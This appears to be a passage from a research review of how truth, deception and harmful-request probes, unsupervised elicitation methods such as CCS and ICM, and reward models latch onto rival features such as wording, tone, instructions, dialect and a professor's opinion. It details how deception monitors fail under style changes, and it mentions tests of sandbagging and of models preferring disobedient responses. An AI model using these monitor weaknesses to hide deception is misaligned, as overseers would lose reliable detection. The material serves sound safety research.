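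Two other experiments kept the probe and changed the wording at test time. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on wrong answers. An "honesty direction" fitted on TruthfulQA questions had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions. On paraphrased questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models, whether the paraphrase replaced words, changed the sentence structure, or translated the question into another language and back.

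*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) provides evidence that a truth probe can rely on more than wording. Its probe learned to detect correct answers in their original form and was then tested on new questions whose answers began with phrases such as "To be precise" or "Simply put". The AUROC fell by about 7%, to 0.926. Differences in how the same answer was phrased accounted for only 5.4% of the variance in the directions that the probe used.

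The two results are compatible, because an opening phrase leaves the answer itself unchanged, while a paraphrase can change every word of the question. The opening phrases were also equally common among correct and incorrect answers, so the probe worked despite wording that carried no information about the label. Weak labels are harder to handle because the wording does predict the label, and the probe can fit the labels better by using it.

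### Confident or hedged

Tone is a plausible rival of this kind, since people who know an answer often state it more firmly. Tone also affects models' accuracy, which varied by more than 80% when Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 expressions such as "I'm sure it's" and "I think it's" to question-answering prompts. Firmer wording does not necessarily improve accuracy. In a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty were associated with answers on question-and-answer websites, and expressions of certainty with questions.

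No published experiment seems to have isolated assertive tone as a rival to truth in a probe. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) has a similar design but studies explanations shown to people. It randomly assigns each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not the explanation contains an error. Varying tone independently of correctness in this way would also work for testing a probe.

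Suppose a researcher trains a probe on true statements in an assertive tone ("It is clear that Paris is in France") and false ones in a hedged tone ("I think Paris is in Vietnam"). Let T be the truth of a statement, as before, and let S be +1 for assertive and −1 for hedged. If truth has strength a and tone has strength s along perpendicular directions, the difference in means gives the score

a²T + s²S.

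T and S agree on every training example, but the test set contains all four combinations. The table gives the predicted scores for a probe that reads only truth, one that reads only tone, and two mixtures.

| Test statement | Truth only (a = 1, s = 0) | Tone only (a = 0, s = 1) | Truth stronger (a = 2, s = 1) | Tone stronger (a = 1, s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, assertive | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
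| True, hedged | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| False, assertive | −1 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| False, hedged | −1 | −1 | −5 | −5 |

The two middle rows are the conflict set, where truth and tone point to opposite labels. If the probe ranks true hedged statements above false assertive ones, it relies more on truth than on tone. Comparing these rows with the two outer rows shows whether tone still contributes, since a probe that responds only to truth gives assertive and hedged versions of a statement the same score. A second probe, trained equally on all four combinations, would show whether truth can be decoded once tone no longer predicts the label.

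In this test, the label has to refer to the claim inside the hedge, because "Paris may be in Vietnam" is not false in the same plain way as "Paris is in Vietnam". Hedges also change a statement's length and probability, so the researcher would have to match hedged and unhedged statements on both. Testing with expressions absent from the training data would separate tone from particular words. To check the tone, the researcher could use the prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), which asks a language model to rate assertiveness from 0 to 1. That paper also found that the same hedge corresponds to quite different levels of internal confidence on different datasets, so a model's hedges are a poor guide to what it knows.

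### Deception probes that read the instructions

Researchers have tested wording more directly for deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained one probe on statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and another on role-play in which a character had a reason to lie. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind the study, notes that the probe scored much lower on ordinary replies unrelated to deception. It may therefore partly detect text about deception instead of deceptive text.

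In the first training set, the label records which instruction the model received. This matches "the model lied" only as far as the model obeys. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out how often the two labels agree. Take situations in which the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, and give each instruction to half of the examples. If the model lies at rate d₁ under the honest instruction and d₂ under the deceptive one, the labels agree on a share

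γ = ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

of the examples. In Jayabahu's game, a model knows whether a secret value is 0 or 1 and should tell the truth to an ally but not to a rival. Under one pair of instructions, Llama 3.1 8B lied at rates of 11.8% and 68.8%, which gives γ = ½(0.882 + 0.688) = 0.785. The remaining 21.5% form a conflict set. Gemma 2 9B obeyed every time, so γ was 1 and nothing in the data could distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector.

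Jayabahu then replaced the model's answers with text that stated no value, so there was nothing to lie about. Probes still distinguished the two instructions with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000. With new instruction wordings and new rounds of the game, the AUROC fell to 0.66 to 0.95. A high score on this kind of data therefore doesn't show that a probe detects lies.

The wording of the instruction can also change which probe a researcher gets. Jayabahu gave 14 versions of the directive about rivals to Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a new truth probe on ally conversations for each. When tested on rivals, these probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe fitted on a reference wording and reused for every version stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, so most of the apparent change in the model was a change in the probe. On one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reused one 0.986, although both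 were perfect on held-out ally conversations.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. These shares depend on how much the options vary, and the instructions ranged from white lies to forgery, while the training data were always simple facts.

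Natarajan and colleagues infer that these probes detect an intention to deceive. But the standard probe also flagged harmless fiction, and it classified one truthful answer as deceptive. In that case, the prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, but the model answered truthfully about software faults in the 737 MAX. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified the answer correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which resembles the confusion between truth and compliance that von Klinski and colleagues found.

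Von Klinski and colleagues also separated lies from the prompts that produce them. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Since only the personas gave false answers, the false answers could be identified from the system prompt alone. In a second version, they put the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. The table shows AUROCs for three earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

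| Probe's training data | Different system prompts | Same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Truthful and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |

The third probe couldn't have learned to predict the label from the prompt, because each prompt in its training data came with both kinds of reply. This pairing removed one rival feature but left another, and the probe scored 0.032 on the test in which the wrong answer obeys a formatting instruction.

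Changes in style can defeat these probes too. According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), deception probes on Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean text but collapsed under eight changes of style. Adding several styles to the training data brought the average AUROC back to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probes had not seen. The paper attributes the collapse to narrow training data rather than a missing signal in the model. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* supports this by splitting activations into principal components. It reports that the components a probe weights most heavily seem to encode surface features of its training data. A language model then selected the components that looked transferable. Probes restricted to these closed 78% of the gap to the best possible selection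 on a test about insider trading, but only 25% on a test about deliberate underperformance.

### Harmless requests in harmful form

Probes for harmful requests show the same weakness, with larger errors. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines on the last token's activation in the last layer of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. A support vector machine separates two groups with a boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. These probes were at least 98% accurate on new requests from the training datasets.

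Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, together with one of two sets of harmful questions. The probes did badly on other datasets, recognising between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, two standard collections. In one of the worst cases, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B with 99.4% accuracy on its own data caught 0.4% of AdvBench. Sentence form may explain part of this failure. Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of instructions ("Write …"), so a probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would miss most of AdvBench.

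A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original datasets, with 84% to 100% accuracy. This shows that the datasets allow the probes to rely on words, but it doesn't prove that they do. To find out, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions to remove the typical pattern.

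| Test requests | Wording | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Same source as the training data | 98.6–100% |
| Harmless | Copied from harmful requests | 8–37% |
| Harmless | Paraphrased afterwards | 83–100% |
| Harmful | From a different collection | 0–43% |

The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless requests that kept the form of harmful ones. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words ("How to kill a Python process").

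We would expect this pattern if form is more salient than harm. As with tone, if a probe's training examples never separate the two, the probe follows whichever is stronger. If that is form, it would flag harmless requests that have the form of harmful ones and miss harmful requests that have the form of harmless ones. Wang and colleagues also plotted the two directions of greatest variance, and the harmful requests and their harmless copies fell into the same cluster.

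Two details weaken the evidence. First, the rewriting prompt specified replacements that resembled the original words (one of its examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes"), so some copies may still have suggested the harmful original to the model. Second, GPT-4o paraphrased only the harmless copies. If the probes respond only to form, they should also miss paraphrased harmful requests, but the results from other collections test this only indirectly because topics changed along with wording.

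Changing the layer, the type of classifier or whether the model had received instruction training made little difference, but asking the model did. When Wang and colleagues had small models from the three families classify requests directly, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. So the models used information about harm that the probes missed. But this test used only the original requests, not the harmless copies, so wording could have helped the models too.

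In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that misuse probes failed under several changes that occur in real use, especially the move from short to long inputs. They designed new kinds of probe that handle long inputs.

### When the labeller prefers the wrong feature

In all these cases the harm labels were roughly right, and the wording predicted them because of how researchers had collected the texts. Weak labels add another source of rival features, the labeller's bias. The best-studied example involves African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

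*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, which found that toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets correlated with surface markers of African American English. Classifiers trained on the labels learned the correlation and were up to two times more likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive than other tweets. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the problem lay in the annotation.

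In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five labelled Twitter datasets. In nearly all comparisons, the classifiers predicted abuse more often for tweets in African American English than for tweets in Standard American English. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) linked toxicity labels to the beliefs of the people who gave them. Annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. For anti-Black language, the scores of Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector, matched these annotators' ratings better than those of others. This is close to a human simulator, since the detector's scores tracked the judgements of a particular group of people.

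A rival feature that comes from the text behaves differently in training, because adding correctly labeled examples can separate it from truth or harm. The moderation review describes how words for social identities become false signals of toxicity when they appear too often in the abusive examples. Adding harmless comments that contain the same words breaks the link, as adding negated statements did for truth.

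Now suppose the labeller is biased. The numbers below are invented, and the true rate of offensive posts is the same in both dialects.

| | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 500 | 500 |
| Offensive, labelled offensive | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless, labelled offensive | 40 | 120 |
| All labelled offensive | 140 (28%) | 220 (44%) |

Dialect predicts the label even though it doesn't predict harm. Collecting more posts doesn't change the percentages. Researchers could add harmless posts in the dialect, the remedy that worked for identity words, but the labeller would wrongly mark 30% of them as harmful, and those examples would teach the classifier to use dialect.

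Even if the researcher balanced the sample by label, a classifier that can decode both harm and dialect would still fit the labels better by using both. The researcher could keep 140 posts labelled offensive and 280 labelled harmless from each dialect, so that dialect no longer predicts the label overall. But about 76 of the 140 African American English posts labelled offensive would still be harmless, compared with 40 of the 140 others. So 21% of the harmless posts in African American English would be labelled offensive, compared with 12.5% of the other harmless posts.

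Better sampling can remove a rival that comes from the text, but correcting a labeller's bias requires better labels or a constraint on what the classifier may use. Adding annotators from the same pool may not help. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who don't speak the dialect are overrepresented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a common source of annotators. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), Xia, Field and Tsvetkov constrained the classifier through adversarial training, which penalises it for relying on signs of the dialect. This substantially reduced false alarms on the dialect and hardly affected performance on a hate-speech dataset. Performance against biased labels is an imperfect measure, because a classifier that had overcome the bias should disagree with some of them. The method also requires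 someone to identify the rival in advance.

Confident tone could affect truth labels in the same way. *Critical or Compliant?* cites earlier findings that a confident tone increases people's trust even in wrong answers. Even if a researcher balances tone across true and false statements, as in the two-by-two test, raters who don't know the answers could still be more likely to label false statements as true when they sound confident.

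## A 2026 stress test with politics, flattery and toxicity

Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent, but most of their rival features were artificial and their largest model dated from 2022. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, and rival features closer to those in real data, including a professor's opinion, political leaning and the toxicity of news comments. The paper tests prompts as well as probes, and none of its methods changes the model's weights.

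### Answers for the easy questions only

The stress test simulates a supervisor who can't label the questions that matter. The supervisor has these hard questions without answers, a set of much easier questions with correct answers, and a model trained only to predict text. The easy questions are Marks and Tegmark's statements of the form "x is larger than y". Each method gives a claim a truth score without the model writing any reasoning first.

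| Method | Labels used | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | none | Compares the log probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | none | Puts the model's own answers into the prompt as worked examples for new questions, then repeats |
| CCS and PCA | none | Find a direction in the activations of contrast pairs |
| Easy-to-hard probe | easy | Learns a direction from the number comparisons |
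| Combined probe | easy | Minimises the CCS loss on hard questions plus an ordinary loss on easy ones |
| Ensembles | none or easy | Add up the scores of 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or PCA components |

The ensembles might work even if truth is not the most prominent feature, as long as some of the directions carry it. Canavan and colleagues weighted the directions in two ways. One adds them one at a time, with a weight of +1 if a direction agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples and −1 otherwise. The other uses the easy questions, with weights proportional to

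exp((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1).

A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. In an ensemble of 128 directions where the other 127 are at chance, that direction gets 30% of the total weight. A direction for political leaning should be close to chance on number comparisons, so this weighting ought to stop it from dominating the ensemble.

The test conditions favoured the unsupervised probes. The researchers read the layer where CCS had done best on the original maths problems. When a method couldn't determine which side of its direction meant "true", they took the side with the higher AUROC. Both choices require correct answers, which a real supervisor wouldn't have.

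### A professor's answer to a maths problem

The first test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, both written by language models. The claim to judge was that the first solution is more correct than the second. In one version, the prompt added "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from a randomly chosen solution. In a second version, one solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. In a third, one solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

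The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with extra punctuation, and within 2 points with changed tense.

A loss of 10 points is larger than it sounds, because the professor is right half of the time. Suppose a method gets 80% of the original problems right, then follows the professor on a share f of the new ones and answers the rest as before. Its accuracy becomes

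0.8(1 − f) + 0.5f,

which is 70% when f is one third. The amount of altered text doesn't explain the difference between the three features either. Changing the tense affects verbs throughout a solution, whereas the professor takes up a single sentence.

Canavan and colleagues call the first feature sycophancy, but following a professor can also be a sensible inference. In ordinary text, a professor's answer to a school maths problem is usually right, and nothing in the prompt shows that this professor guesses. The answer is therefore useful evidence for a small model that cannot solve the problem without writing down its steps. Punctuation and tense give no evidence about whether an answer is right. To test whether the methods follow the professor's answer as evidence or because it is prominent, one could attribute it to someone who is usually wrong at maths and see whether they still follow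 it.

Cluster normalisation, which had helped CCS when Alice stated an opinion, brought no appreciable improvement here for either CCS or PCA.

### Politics and toxicity

The second dataset, LIAR, consists of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has separate labels for factual correctness and political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. Canavan and colleagues used two versions of the prompt that differed only in the final claim, which was either that the statement is politically left-wing or that it is factually correct.

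When the prompt asked about political stance, every method's answers agreed more with stance than with correctness. When it asked about correctness, this was still true of every method except the ensembles of PCA components.

The third dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments from a news site with labels for several kinds of incivility. One prompt was about whether a comment was toxic, and another was about whether it was sexually explicit. The methods mostly identified toxicity with the first prompt. With the second, the predictions of every method except bootstrapped prompting agreed with the toxicity labels about as much as with the explicitness labels, or more.

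Only the prompt can direct a purely unsupervised method to the intended feature, and here it usually failed to. PCA ensembles avoided political leaning but not toxicity, and bootstrapped prompting did the reverse, so a supervisor without labels for the hard questions would not know which of the two to trust.

### Was salience measured?

Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that salience explains these results. On this account, the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, political leaning is more salient than factual correctness, and toxicity is more salient than sexual explicitness. But they infer each feature's salience from the same results that salience is supposed to explain.

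Two findings do support a common cause. Quite different methods, from prompting to PCA, mostly found the same feature, so the result didn't depend on one algorithm. On LIAR, the result was political leaning whichever feature the prompt named, so it didn't depend on the wording of one request either.

But other properties of the data could produce the same pattern. The professor's answer may count as evidence. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether a politician's claim about a state budget is correct, which would leave a method little truth to find, regardless of how the features rank. Toxicity and sexual explicitness overlap in meaning, so a method that agrees equally well with both sets of labels may be detecting general offensiveness. These problems have different remedies. For example, a more knowledgeable model would help with the politician's claims, but not necessarily with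 the other two problems.

Salience would be easy to measure for the probes, because these datasets have labels for both features. A researcher could compare the variance of the contrast-pair differences along the political-leaning direction with their variance along the truth direction. PCA necessarily favours the direction with the larger variance, so the informative test is whether the variances also predict which feature CCS, the easy-to-hard probe and the prompts will follow. If a method followed political leaning even though it had the smaller variance, salience in this sense could not explain the result.

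In a side experiment on the maths problems with the professor, Canavan and colleagues rescaled the directions in their ensembles to have equal variance. Rescaling should weaken a rival whose advantage is its variance, but it made performance worse. It also amplifies directions that contain mostly noise, so the result doesn't refute the hypothesis.

### Labels that predict one another

The stress test followed much more encouraging results from 2025. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which has a model label a dataset itself and then fine-tunes it on those labels. ICM looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. For a set of examples x with labels y, this mutual predictability is

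P = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples),

where p is the probability the model gives to a label when the other examples and their labels are in its prompt. Giving every example the same label would also make each label easy to predict, so ICM subtracts the number of contradictions I, such as two different answers to one problem that are both marked as correct. The total score is

U = αP − I,

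with α usually set to 50 at the start.

There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight randomly labelled examples and adds or revises one label at a time. It chooses the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, ICM still keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), which lets the search undo early mistakes. T shrinks as the search goes on. With the published settings, a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth.

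The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models on different labels. The maths task uses the 8-billion-parameter model and the other tasks use the 70-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the accuracy of a CCS probe at its best layer.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
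| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is better? (Alpaca) | 65.5% (crowd workers) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

On a fourth task, judging which of two blog posts a man had written, people were right about 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, as did training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's replies, and trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet to earn high scores from it. On average, this assistant did as well as one trained with human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding.

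The errors in ICM's labels also did less damage than random errors. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, and the corrupted labels gave worse results as prompt examples. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task.

ICM's dependence on the model's understanding also limits it. Wen and colleagues built a dataset of poem pairs in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. They conclude that it cannot find a concept that isn't salient to the model. Here "salient" means that the model connects the concept with the task as described, which is different from variance along a direction.

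The poem task has an arbitrary target, whereas the stress test's target is truth and its rival feature is the salient one. Labels that follow a rival feature can be mutually predictable too. This weakens Wen and colleagues' argument that mutual predictability answers Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many features satisfy the rules of logic. For example, on 100 of the maths problems with the professor, the model might give each label a probability of 0.95 when all the labels follow the professor, and 0.8 when all of them are correct. P would then be 100 × log 0.95 ≈ −5 for the professor's labels and 100 × log 0.8 ≈ −22 for the correct ones. Neither set contains a contradiction, so ICM's score would be higher for the professor's labels. These probabilities are invented, but a researcher could measure the real ones before running the search, and so measure salience independently of the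 outcome.

The theory behind ICM has the same weakness. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM, bootstrapping and debate between models as ways of making a model's answers jointly more probable according to the pretrained model. It proves that this improves accuracy when the pretrained model's probabilities approximate well how the data arise. That condition is doubtful where people are consistently wrong, because the model learned from what people wrote.

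More coherent labels can be less accurate, as an experiment with survey questions shows. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict the survey answers of different personas. For the three personas with the worst results, the researchers collected human answers to the four questions on which ICM was least confident, held those answers fixed, and ran the search again. Accuracy rose substantially, with the largest gain for Nigeria (33%), while coherence fell. A few trusted labels corrected much of the error, but they came from people who could give the right answers.

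### Why the benchmarks were favourable

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which components of ICM mattered. They used the same datasets and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and one given correct labels each method closed.

| Method | Few-shot prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
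| Bootstrapping with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Neither method searches for mutually predictable labels, although bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example worked almost as well as a prompt full of correctly labelled examples. A random label carries no information about which answers are right, so the example must have helped by showing the model the kind of task. Alpaca therefore isn't a demanding test of a method for finding truth.

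Shrivastava and colleagues list three favourable conditions in these experiments. Correct and incorrect examples were about equally common, every example had a definite answer, and no widespread feature was more salient than the right answer. The evidence for the last condition is again mostly that the methods succeeded.

Some scores also benefited from details of the setup. On TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues' consistency rule used the correct labels, because it required answers to the same question to receive the same predicted label if they shared a correct label. If the model recognised one answer as false, the rule could make it label the question's other false answers correctly even when it was unsure about them. ICM was also hard to reproduce. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples, and someone without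 the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop.

The advantage also disappeared with more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about 10 percentage points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. The additional correct labels probably taught the model something new, which its own labels could not do.

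Canavan and colleagues also removed the other two conditions. Compared with a balanced training set, CCS and PCA did much worse when all the maths solutions in the set were correct, but about as well or better when all were incorrect. This is surprising, because normalisation should remove truth from the probe's training data in both cases.

Canavan and colleagues tested examples without definite answers by mixing statements of political values with maths solutions, using Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would give the political statements scores in the middle, but the scores were about as confident for politics as for maths. They report that bootstrapped prompting came to classify all politically liberal answers as correct, while CCS separated the maths from the politics. Both methods used a feature other than truth when the question had no correct answer.

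### Rival features in fine-tuning

Canavan and colleagues point out that the stress test did not cover fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so its results concern prompts and probes on a model with fixed weights. The test included bootstrapping, a simpler relative of ICM, only as a prompting method.

Later work has filled part of this gap. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues published the experiments in which AI agents searched for better ways to fine-tune on weak labels. One of the agents' methods trained a CCS probe on the strong model and gave less weight to weak labels that the probe contradicted. After further training that rewarded confident and consistent answers, this method reached a PGR of 0.93 on chat preferences. So CCS can be useful in fine-tuning, but nobody had added a more salient rival to this dataset. On the coding task, the agents found a rival themselves. They grouped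 the solutions by which language model had written them and made use of the differences in how many correct solutions each group contained.

The fine-tuning experiment closest to the stress test is *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a 2026 study carried out partly by an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to sort passages in which two features always coincided, for example to separate Spanish code from English prose. The conflict set for that pair was Spanish prose and English code. The study repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and trained probes on the same passages.

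Unlike the stress test, it measured salience separately from the outcome, as the size of the average difference in activations between passages with a feature and passages without it. This measure accurately predicted which feature a probe followed, which makes Canavan and colleagues' explanation more plausible for their probes. It predicted much less accurately which feature the fine-tuned models followed.

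Naming the intended feature in the prompt moved the fine-tuned models towards it in the large majority of cases but hardly moved the probes. Asking for factual correctness might therefore work with a fine-tuned model, even though it had no effect on most methods in the stress test. Naming the feature worked less well for harder features such as lying in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but it worked for these in a 27-billion-parameter model.

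Sycophancy was one of the weakest features in the fine-tuning study, although the professor's opinion did the most damage in the stress test. Sycophancy means different things in the two experiments. In the fine-tuning study, a sycophantic reply accepts a user's inaccurate claim, so a model has to detect the inaccuracy to recognise the reply as sycophantic. In the stress test, a model only has to match the number in the professor's sentence with the number in one of the solutions.

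The study's author thinks it more likely than not that at least one of its conclusions is wrong, because AI systems ran so many of the experiments, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. The study also used labels that fit both the intended feature and its rival perfectly. A supervisor who judges political statements partly by their politics would produce labels that fit the rival better than the truth. Naming factual correctness in the prompt would then have to overcome those labels as well as the rival's salience.

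## Reward models that learned to prefer familiar text

Most of the experiments described so far used probes and prompts instead of fine-tuning. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on data consistent with several features, then tested which feature the models had learned. Their largest model was LLaMA-30B, an open model from 2023.

To turn it into a reward model, which scores responses to an instruction, they replaced its last layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs a single number instead of a prediction of the next token. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the model's probability that the first is better is

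σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the sigmoid function. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on about 650 pairs of responses, labelled by which one followed the instruction better.

These labels were far more reliable than weak labels. Most pairs contained one clearly good response and one clearly bad one, and a student who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 94% of the labels. But good responses tend to be helpful, accurate and easy to predict, so several features could explain even correct labels.

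### From Python to US history

Clymer and colleagues built 69 "distribution shifts", each pairing a training dataset with a different test dataset. Most are "extreme", meaning the two datasets differ a lot but don't target any particular error. The test questions may require another skill, be much harder, have better responses to choose between, come in another language or context, or look unlike anything on the internet.

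The remaining shifts distinguish instruction-following from rival features. Some test whether the reward model prefers what a human-like character would say. Others reverse a superficial cue, such as length: in one, the better response is always shorter in training and always longer in the test.

To measure success, Clymer and colleagues defined

elicitation = S / T,

where S is the model's accuracy on the test data after training on the other dataset. T is its accuracy after training on the test task itself with the best available method, which estimates what the model is capable of. If S is 72% and T is 90%, elicitation is 80%.

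Training on Python problems gave 87% elicitation on US history and 96% on problems in a made-up variant of Python. Training on easy visual puzzles gave 75% on hard ones. These results might suggest that the model had learned a general concept of following instructions. But *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, a later paper that rated questions by how thousands of models had answered them, found that training on easy or hard data often carries over only to a limited range of difficulties.

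### A hundred dollars to disobey

Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-30B on a mixture of general instructions from the Alpaca dataset and exam questions from MMLU. In a simplified version of one test, the instruction is to name a barking animal without using capital letters, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. The fine-tuned model often preferred responses that disobeyed instructions of this kind.

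"Often" means about half the time, since the published results for this shift imply an accuracy of about 50%. A model that reliably favoured the reward would score close to 0%. The result shows that the model hadn't learned to follow instructions, but it doesn't show what the model had learned instead. Some of the other tests are more informative. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of always choosing the response to which the original model assigns a higher probability.

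| Training data | Test | Fine-tuned model | More probable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12% | 14% |
| Visual puzzles | Questions that tempt people into a logical mistake | 13% | 37% |
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42% | 18% |
| Mathematics | Rewards for disobeying | 46% | 48% |
| Python | Common misconceptions | 59% | 41% |
| Visual puzzles | Sycophancy | 94% | 52% |

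LLaMA-30B reached at least 92% accuracy on all of these tests when trained on the test task, so it could tell the responses apart. In the first two rows, it consistently followed something other than the instruction. For example, it chose the helpful answer 88% of the time when the instruction asked for an unhelpful one.

Accuracy on the sycophancy test depended heavily on the training data. It was 94% after training on visual puzzles, but only about 42% after training on the mixture of instructions and exam questions. Replacing six of the mixture's 650 training pairs with examples from the sycophancy test completely changed its result. The preference for short responses was harder to change. It persisted even when 10% of the training pairs favoured long ones, perhaps because the model memorised the exceptions.

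### A shortcut through probability?

Clymer and colleagues noticed that the fine-tuned model did best where the more probable response was usually the right one. They compared it with a rule that chooses the response with the lower perplexity (the higher average log probability per token). Across the 69 shifts, the rule's accuracy and the model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.7. The model chose the same response as the rule on 70% of the test examples, but the correct response on only 66%. Within most shifts, it was also more likely to be wrong on an example that the rule got wrong.

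Nothing built into a reward model makes it favour probable text. Its last layer starts from random weights, and swapping all the labels would reverse its preferences. Differences in capability don't explain the correlation either, because T was close to 100% on most test sets and hardly correlated with accuracy after fine-tuning.

Another possible explanation is that the model learned to choose the more probable response as a shortcut. This rule is 78% accurate on the training data for the extreme shifts and 67% accurate on the training data for the others, so following it would have helped in training. If so, the model should rely on the rule more when the rule fits the training data better. Clymer and colleagues measured reliance by taking the test examples that the model, the rule, or both got wrong and calculating the share that both got wrong. The rule's accuracy on the training data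 barely predicted this share (r = 0.2).

This is weak evidence against a learned shortcut. At least 19 of the 69 shifts use the same mixture of Alpaca and MMLU for training. The rule's accuracy on that mixture is the same for all of those shifts, so it cannot explain any differences among them. How strongly the model represents probability could also matter more than how well probability fits the labels, as in the example of the thousand statements.

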